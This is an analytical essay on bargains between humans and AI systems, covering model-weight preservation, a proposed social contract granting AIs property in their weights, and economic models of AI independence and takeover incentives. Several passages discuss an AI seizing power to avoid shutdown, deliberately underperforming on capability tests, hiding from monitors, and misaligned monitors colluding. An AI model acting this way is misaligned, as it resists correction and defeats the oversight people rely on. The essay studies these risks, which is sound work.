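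A deal between a person and an AI system needs little trust when neither side has to wait long for the other to deliver. But such a deal can't easily secure what people want most, a promise not to seize power, because nobody can confirm when the promise is made that the system will keep it.

Longer-term offers are harder to believe. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) suggests that people could promise to help these AIs with whatever harmless things they want in the long run. A commenter objected that no company can be sure of having the power to keep such a promise, and that making it might damage the credibility of human promises in general. A government could promise more, but it would first have to believe the danger was serious.

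### What Anthropic has promised its models

Anthropic has already made promises to its models without asking for anything in return. On 4 November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the commitment in *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen from other developers.

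In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Anthropic then standardized the process and published a support page. In January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full procedure. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that paying subscribers can still use the model, and that Anthropic arranged for it to publish weekly essays for at least three months.

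These promises are believable mainly because they are public and easy to keep. Anthropic acted on some of them within months, and if it broke them it would lose some of the trust it needs for any future deal. But no model can enforce them, and they may lapse if the company fails. They also give very little to a model with its own goals, since stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. In its documentation, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

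In Salib and Goldstein's terms, a promise not to delete a model is a protection from harm, which they think is too weak to prevent a conflict. The promise could still make a deal possible, because the foundation that Redwood Research proposes can't pay a model years later, or check how it behaved, if the developer has deleted it.

### The Synthetic Social Contract

Sekatskaya, a philosopher, wants to give AI systems much stronger guarantees. In her Synthetic Social Contract, deleting a digital agent would be a crime, and the agent would own its weights and the computers it needs to exist. Nobody could take this property away, just as nobody may take away a person's right to bodily integrity. In return, the agents would obey the law, pay taxes and answer for the harm they caused. Governments would extend these rights gradually as each side earned the other's trust.

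Her main argument is that people cannot permanently control agents faster and more intelligent than they are, and that threatening such agents with deletion or retraining teaches them to hide their goals. She thinks such an agent would seize power mainly because humans could otherwise turn it off. If its existence were secure, a takeover would be an unnecessary risk.

An agent that doesn't fear shutdown may still want people's resources, which is another reason to attack in Salib and Goldstein's model. Sekatskaya replies that agents would depend on people for electricity, chips and functioning institutions. Several different agents would also have reason to unite against any one that tried to take over, since it would threaten them too. But the agents might instead unite against humans, and she accepts that the contract can't guarantee peace.

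She also disagrees with Salib and Goldstein about what people may know and control. She would judge agents by whether they obey the law, leave their internal workings private, as democracies do with citizens' thoughts, and let them modify themselves without interference. Salib and Goldstein oppose general rights to privacy and self-modification because a system that can secretly become more powerful may stop needing peace while people still think they are safe.

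Humans could repeal a law against deleting AI systems, so an AI system has only limited reason to trust such a law. It would have more reason to trust an arrangement in which it controlled its own computers, because people could not then easily delete it if they changed their minds. But they also could not easily stop it if it broke the agreement.

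## When one party no longer needs the other

Sekatskaya expects AI systems to remain peaceful partly because they will need people to supply electricity and chips. If they stopped needing people, norms of mutual benefit would give them little reason to remain peaceful. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about people who need others' help and have nothing to offer in return.

### The vulnerability objection

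If people owe each other justice only because each gains from the other's restraint, nobody owes justice to a person who will always need more from others than she can contribute. Hume's creatures who were too weak to resist us were in this position. Gauthier accepted this consequence and wrote, in a passage that the economist Robert Sugden quotes, that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Critics think this shows that a theory of mutual benefit is not a theory of justice.

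Vanderschraaf, in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replied that the objection assumes only contributors may receive a share. He dropped this requirement and used a game to show that self-interested people could still follow the resulting rules. In each round of the game, as Eriksson (2022) describes it in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, players meet in random pairs, and a provider has a good to divide with a recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, but an inactive one, who may be ill or very young, can do nothing. The rule is to offer half to every innocent person. Anyone who offers an innocent person less becomes guilty. Providers then give the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject the guilty person's offers.

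Suppose the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth 0.7, because people meet their most urgent needs first. A provider who shares gives up 0.3, and an inactive person who receives half gains 0.7. When a certain woman is active, she provides in half the rounds, always for an inactive partner. When she is inactive, she meets a provider in half the rounds. She gains from a rule that includes the inactive if she is inactive more than 30% of the time. Vanderschraaf's own figure for a similar case is about 29%.

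This explains why healthy people would share with the temporarily ill, since they expect to be ill themselves. Eriksson points out that it doesn't explain why they would share with someone they know will always be inactive. They could do better with a rule that leaves that person out.

Sugden discusses a similar game about workers who support each other through illness. Suppose there are ten workers, each falls ill once in ten weeks, and the others each pay £10 to whoever is ill. One of the ten can never pay. If the scheme includes her, each of the other nine pays £90 and receives £80. If it excludes her, each pays and receives £80. The nine benefit either way, because money matters more to people when they can't work, but excluding her saves each of them £10.

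Once everybody follows the inclusive rule, a worker who refuses to pay for her loses his own right to support, so self-interest keeps the rule going. But two self-interested people would never have started such a scheme if only one could help the other. Sugden concludes that the workers include her out of humanity, and he sees no need to call this justice. Eriksson adds that self-interested people will uphold almost any rule if the punishments are suitable, which leaves unexplained why they would choose punishments that make them share with someone who can't repay them.

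Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections: that a theory of justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. Van Schoelandt accepts the second and thinks defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third matters most for people who may one day depend on the restraint of much stronger AI systems. An inclusive rule might outlast the conditions that produced it, but agents that can quickly renegotiate their rules would have an incentive to exclude people who no longer contribute.

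Cohen (2016) is more hopeful about the theory. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, he argues that it can require decent treatment for many animals while allowing some beings more moral standing than others. But most people would want a superior AI to grant them more standing than a decently treated animal has.

### Cooperation without a contract

In *Distributive Justice and Co-Operation in a World of Humans and Non-Humans*, Coeckelbergh (2009) tried to extend justice to animals and artificial agents by looking at what they do together with us, rather than at the traits philosophers usually consider, such as the ability to reason or suffer. Rawls treated society as a cooperative scheme and applied principles of justice to those who take part in it. Human society also depends on farm animals, and may come to depend on robots. Coeckelbergh argues that if they take part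 in the scheme, we should ask whether they get a fair share of what it produces.

Observers can see whether two parties work together without settling whether either is conscious. The parties don't need to be equal in ability. The law treats a bank and a borrower as equal parties to a mortgage, even though the bank is far more powerful. The parties also don't have to consent, since nobody signs the social contract and most people couldn't leave society if they tried.

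This argument is reasonable for people who already want to treat contributors fairly, but it gives a self-interested party no reason to do so. An ox that pulls a plough contributes a great deal, but it can't hold out for better terms, and the farmer gains nothing by offering them. Coeckelbergh deliberately uses dependence and cooperation as his test rather than benefit, so he has moved away from the kind of theory Gauthier defended.

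Under Coeckelbergh's test, a pet that lives and works with people falls within justice, but a wild animal of the same species usually doesn't. He accepts that a non-human falls outside justice in situations where there is little or no dependence and no cooperation, though it may have other moral claims. If the same test applied to an AI's duties, people who had no dealings with the AI would fall outside justice too. People who relied on an AI that got nothing from them would be a harder case, because the dependence would run only one way.

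### When exchange stops paying

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how long humans and AI systems could both keep gaining when humans are the weaker party. His model treats all people as one party and all AI systems as the other, and the two divide one unit of resources.

The AI's capability is how much it produces per unit of resources, measured by its own goals. Its independence is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At an independence of 0 the AI can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them. The upkeep share is the minimum share humans must receive for their labour, institutions and infrastructure to survive.

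AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. If it makes them s times as productive, the human payoff from a share x is

1 − e^(−sx).

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. With AI, they get the same payoff when sx = 1, so they need a share x of 1/s to be as well off as before. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them.

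Suppose the upkeep share is 0.3, the AI's capability is 100, and the AI doesn't care about people. The AI's own no-interaction baseline is what it could produce with all the resources and no human help:

| AI's independence | AI's output without humans | AI's output if humans get 0.3 | Human shares from which both gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 70 | 0.3 up to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 0.3 up to 0.5 |
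| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | none |
| 0.9 | 90 | 70 | none |

Humans could be as well off as before with 0.25, but they can't keep their institutions running on less than 0.3. Once independence reaches 0.7, the AI produces at least as much alone as it does by paying 0.3. In general, there is an exchange from which both sides gain only if

independence < 1 − (the larger of the upkeep share and the restoring share).

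This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Making the AI ten times as capable would multiply both output columns by ten, and exchange would still fail at the same point. A very capable AI that still needed people could therefore go on trading with them, while a weaker one that didn't need them would have no reason to. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent, which would be false if new tasks that only people can do kept appearing.

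### A deal that leaves people worse off

Even when an agreement could benefit both sides, they may settle on one that doesn't. Bargaining only protects each party from doing worse than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. For humans, this may be far worse than their lives before AI, because without a deal the AI might fight them or outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose failed talks would leave humans with half their earlier payoff, and the upkeep share is only 0.1. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give humans little more than 0.1, because that is enough to keep them working. With resources four times as productive, humans get a payoff of 0.330, about 52% of what they had before AI. They accept because refusing would leave them with 50%. The deal is peaceful and better for both parties than no deal, but humans still lose nearly half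 of what they would have had without AI, and this can happen even when the AI depends on them completely.

Mohseni traces a hypothetical path along which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Independence alone would end beneficial exchange 63% of the way along, but the AI's growing bargaining power ends it earlier, at 27%.

Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. An AI that no longer needs people will still leave them the restoring share if they could otherwise destroy more than that fraction of its potential output, which is a quarter in the example. The same damage gives people less leverage over a more productive AI, since a loss of 50 is half the output of an AI that can produce 100 but only a twentieth of the output of one that can produce 1,000. Such a deal also would not benefit both sides relative to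 the no-interaction baseline, because the AI would be giving people part of its output to leave it alone, much as Hume's traveller pays the robber.

### How much would the AI have to care?

An AI might leave people well off because it cares about them. Mohseni represents the AI's alignment by a number a between 0 and 1, which is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. It gives the remaining 1 − a to its own output.

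If a fully independent AI with capability k leaves humans a quarter of the resources, it gives up 0.25k of output and humans get 0.632. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if

0.632a > 0.25k(1 − a).

That is a minimum, because the AI might prefer a smaller gift. An AI with all the bargaining power will choose the share it likes best, so humans end up above their old level only if the AI still wants to give them more once they reach it. At that level, an extra unit of resources is worth about 1.47 to humans and k to the AI, so a must exceed k/(k + 1.47).

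| AI's capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so an alignment of 0.9 has no meaning by itself. The trend towards 1 holds whatever fixed units we choose, but only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to people.

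Much of the argument depends on this assumption. If resources became more productive in human hands as fast as AI became more capable, the last column would stay at 0.40. People would need an ever smaller share, and the AI would give up no more than before by leaving it to them. Mohseni replies that technology reduces people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is plausible for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but an AI with a limited goal would have much less reason to take what people have.

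Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. When the AI's goals were insatiable, 42% of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. When the value of its goals didn't grow with capability, none did. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

An AI with a limited goal still poses a problem if people value being able to correct it as well as having enough to live on. An AI with its own goal loses something each time it accepts a correction, and it loses more when human oversight works better. So it must care about people to some degree before it will let them keep that power, even if supporting them takes few resources. Training may also make an AI care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. In the model, such an AI counts as caring less about people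 than its nominal alignment suggests.

### Promises made before the balance shifts

Suppose people can still halt the development of more powerful AI. An AI that wants development to continue might promise to treat them well later. But once it is stronger, it can renegotiate, and people can't rely much on a promise that it would then have no reason to keep.

The result can be bad for both sides. Suppose halting development now would leave humans with 6 units and the AI with 4. Continuing would produce 100 units, and both sides would prefer a split of 10 for humans and 90 for the AI to halting. But if humans expect the stronger AI to leave them only 3, they will halt. They would continue if the AI could bind itself now to leave them 10.

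A little more care doesn't necessarily solve this. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans sometimes halted even though both sides could have gained by continuing. This happened in 65% of possible future situations if the AI had no alignment, and in 86% if its alignment was 0.8. The more aligned AI had already given humans a better deal, so they had more to lose by continuing. Such halts disappeared only when alignment passed about 0.995.

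People also need to know when to stop an AI. If they stop every AI that scores as highly capable on tests, even a well-meaning one has a reason to do badly on them, provided it values continuing to operate and can easily hide its ability. Deliberately doing badly would then not show that an AI was misaligned. Mohseni's result also assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough for people to keep trusting low scores.

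### Selection against care

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the alignment of these systems may change over time. Suppose one variant leaves people a quarter of its resources and another leaves them nothing. If variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the second will take over unless sanctions take at least a quarter of its resources on average. If monitors catch it 60% of the time and confiscate half of what it has, it loses 30% on average and dies out. If it learns to hide and they catch it only 40% of the time, it loses 20% and spreads.

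When AI systems monitor one another, there is a tipping point, because misaligned monitors won't report other misaligned systems. Suppose that if all monitors were honest, they would catch 80% of offenders and confiscate half their resources. The misaligned variant then dies out if it starts as less than 37.5% of the population and takes over if it starts as more.

Selection favoured cooperation in the calculation by Tewolde and colleagues because cooperative models earned more from one another. An AI gets no such return from caring for people who can't repay it. One generous AI can't make up for the rest, because if it is the only one supporting humans, it keeps fewer resources than its rivals and its share of the total shrinks. But this assumes that AIs with more resources grow faster. Developers might retire a variant that hoarded resources, and customers might refuse to use it. Mohseni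 counts both as sanctions, but the result doesn't show how strong these pressures would be.

The human side also consists of many parties. If many people can supply what an AI needs equally well, they will undercut one another, as competing glove manufacturers do, until each gets no more than they would without a deal. Whoever controls something scarce, such as advanced chips, does much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, a group of 5% of the population that controlled what the AI needed stayed better off than before until the AI's independence passed 0.92, even if the AI cared about nobody. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needed an alignment of 0.81 when its independence was only 0.5. This gap came from assuming that the majority had less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Without those assumptions, the majority needed no alignment at that level of independence.

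### Thompson's four restraints

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about what self-interest can do. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc for them and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal.

The AI will buy rather than steal if a government can still punish it and the threat of punishment is believable. The threat is believable only if humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. If a theft costs them £100 and punishing it costs £150, they will tolerate it, and the AI will steal.

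Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If the AI takes everything, people move to a rival, so it may let them keep part of what they produce so that they stay. This protection fails if people can't move or if the rivals collude. Agents that can agree on the price of a bottle of water could presumably also agree on how much to take from people. Competition is also limited in Mohseni's model, because rival AIs will bid for human help only up to what it adds to their output, which is a tenth when independence is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1.

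If people have nowhere to go, the AI may still hold back for the sake of its own future income. Suppose it can take 10 units of zinc this year, after which discouraged people produce only 2 a year for it to take. Or it can tax them at 6 a year indefinitely. If d is the value it places on a unit next year compared with one today, taxing is at least as good when

6/(1 − d) ≥ 10 + 2d/(1 − d),

that is, when d is at least 1/2. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. An AI that expects its developer or a rival to replace it soon may be much less so.

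The last restraint works even if the AI will deal with people only once. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has refined yet, and people produce only enough for themselves until it pays in advance. If the zinc is worth 5 to the AI on delivery and its next best project is worth 3 now, it will pay as long as it values a later unit at least 0.6 times as much as a present one. Thompson presents this as the bleakest case for humans, although in the model they get their highest payoff when the AI pays. A greater difficulty is that the game ends on delivery, because an AI strong enough to take all the zinc could presumably take back its payment too.

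Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can't punish it and have nowhere to go. But the last three restraints work only if people produce something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose it could seize the land and run its own refineries there, producing 8 a year. It would then always gain more by taking the land than by collecting 6 a year in taxes. A more patient AI would have even more reason to take the land, because it would care more about the extra 2 units in future years.

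### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists have an argument that people could remain useful even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 machine designs or refine 10 kilograms of zinc, while a person can produce one design or refine one kilogram. The AI gives up 10 designs for each kilogram it refines, but the person gives up only one. If the AI trades her 5 designs for each kilogram she refines, it ends up with 5 more designs per kilogram than if it had refined the zinc itself, and she gets five times as many designs as she could have made in the same time.

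Thompson uses this argument to explain why a superintelligent AI would still want human output. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose version Mohseni discusses, used it to argue that most people might keep well-paid jobs. The argument is correct as long as computing power is scarce and the AI has more valuable uses for it than refining zinc.

The calculation compares only the uses of each party's time, but people also need food, land and energy. Suppose a worker refines 8 kilograms a day, and the land and energy that support her could run machines that refine 20. An AI that controls those resources loses 12 kilograms a day by leaving them to her. Smith recognised this exception, noting that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to build more AI could bring a net gain. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows only that independence is below 1. People stay as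 well off as before only if what they add is also worth more than the share they need.

Owning property can protect people whose work no longer does. If the worker owns the land, the AI has to rent it from her, and she may live very comfortably without refining anything. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on what they own under laws that all parties accept. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights to contract and own property relies on a similar legal order. But someone must enforce those laws against an AI that would gain by breaking them. If people can't, another AI must do it, or the AI must have a built-in constraint. Either way, people would again depend on what an AI had been built to care about or do.

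### Surviving and being better off

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Thompson asks when an AI would stop short of taking everything. The AI that taxes people at 6 units a year meets this standard, but it gives them nothing in return, so they are worse off than if it had never existed. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output. They would survive, perhaps in good health, but be no better off than before AI.

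Very unequal partnerships show how much the two standards can differ. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from independent organisms. They have survived inside other cells, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which now controls them. Domesticated animals survive in large numbers because people control their breeding. Even survival isn't secure once the stronger partner has an alternative. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

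An AI that needs nothing from people might also leave them alone. If it could get everything it wanted without touching their land, energy or materials, people would keep what they had before AI, even though neither side gained from the other. Mohseni accepts this possibility but doesn't expect it from an AI with insatiable goals, which would want those resources too.

People can influence which of these outcomes they get as long as AI systems need their labour, chips and power. Mohseni recommends tracking that dependence as closely as capability and, while people can still halt AI development, building devices that bind AI to later terms. A device they negotiate afterwards will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.
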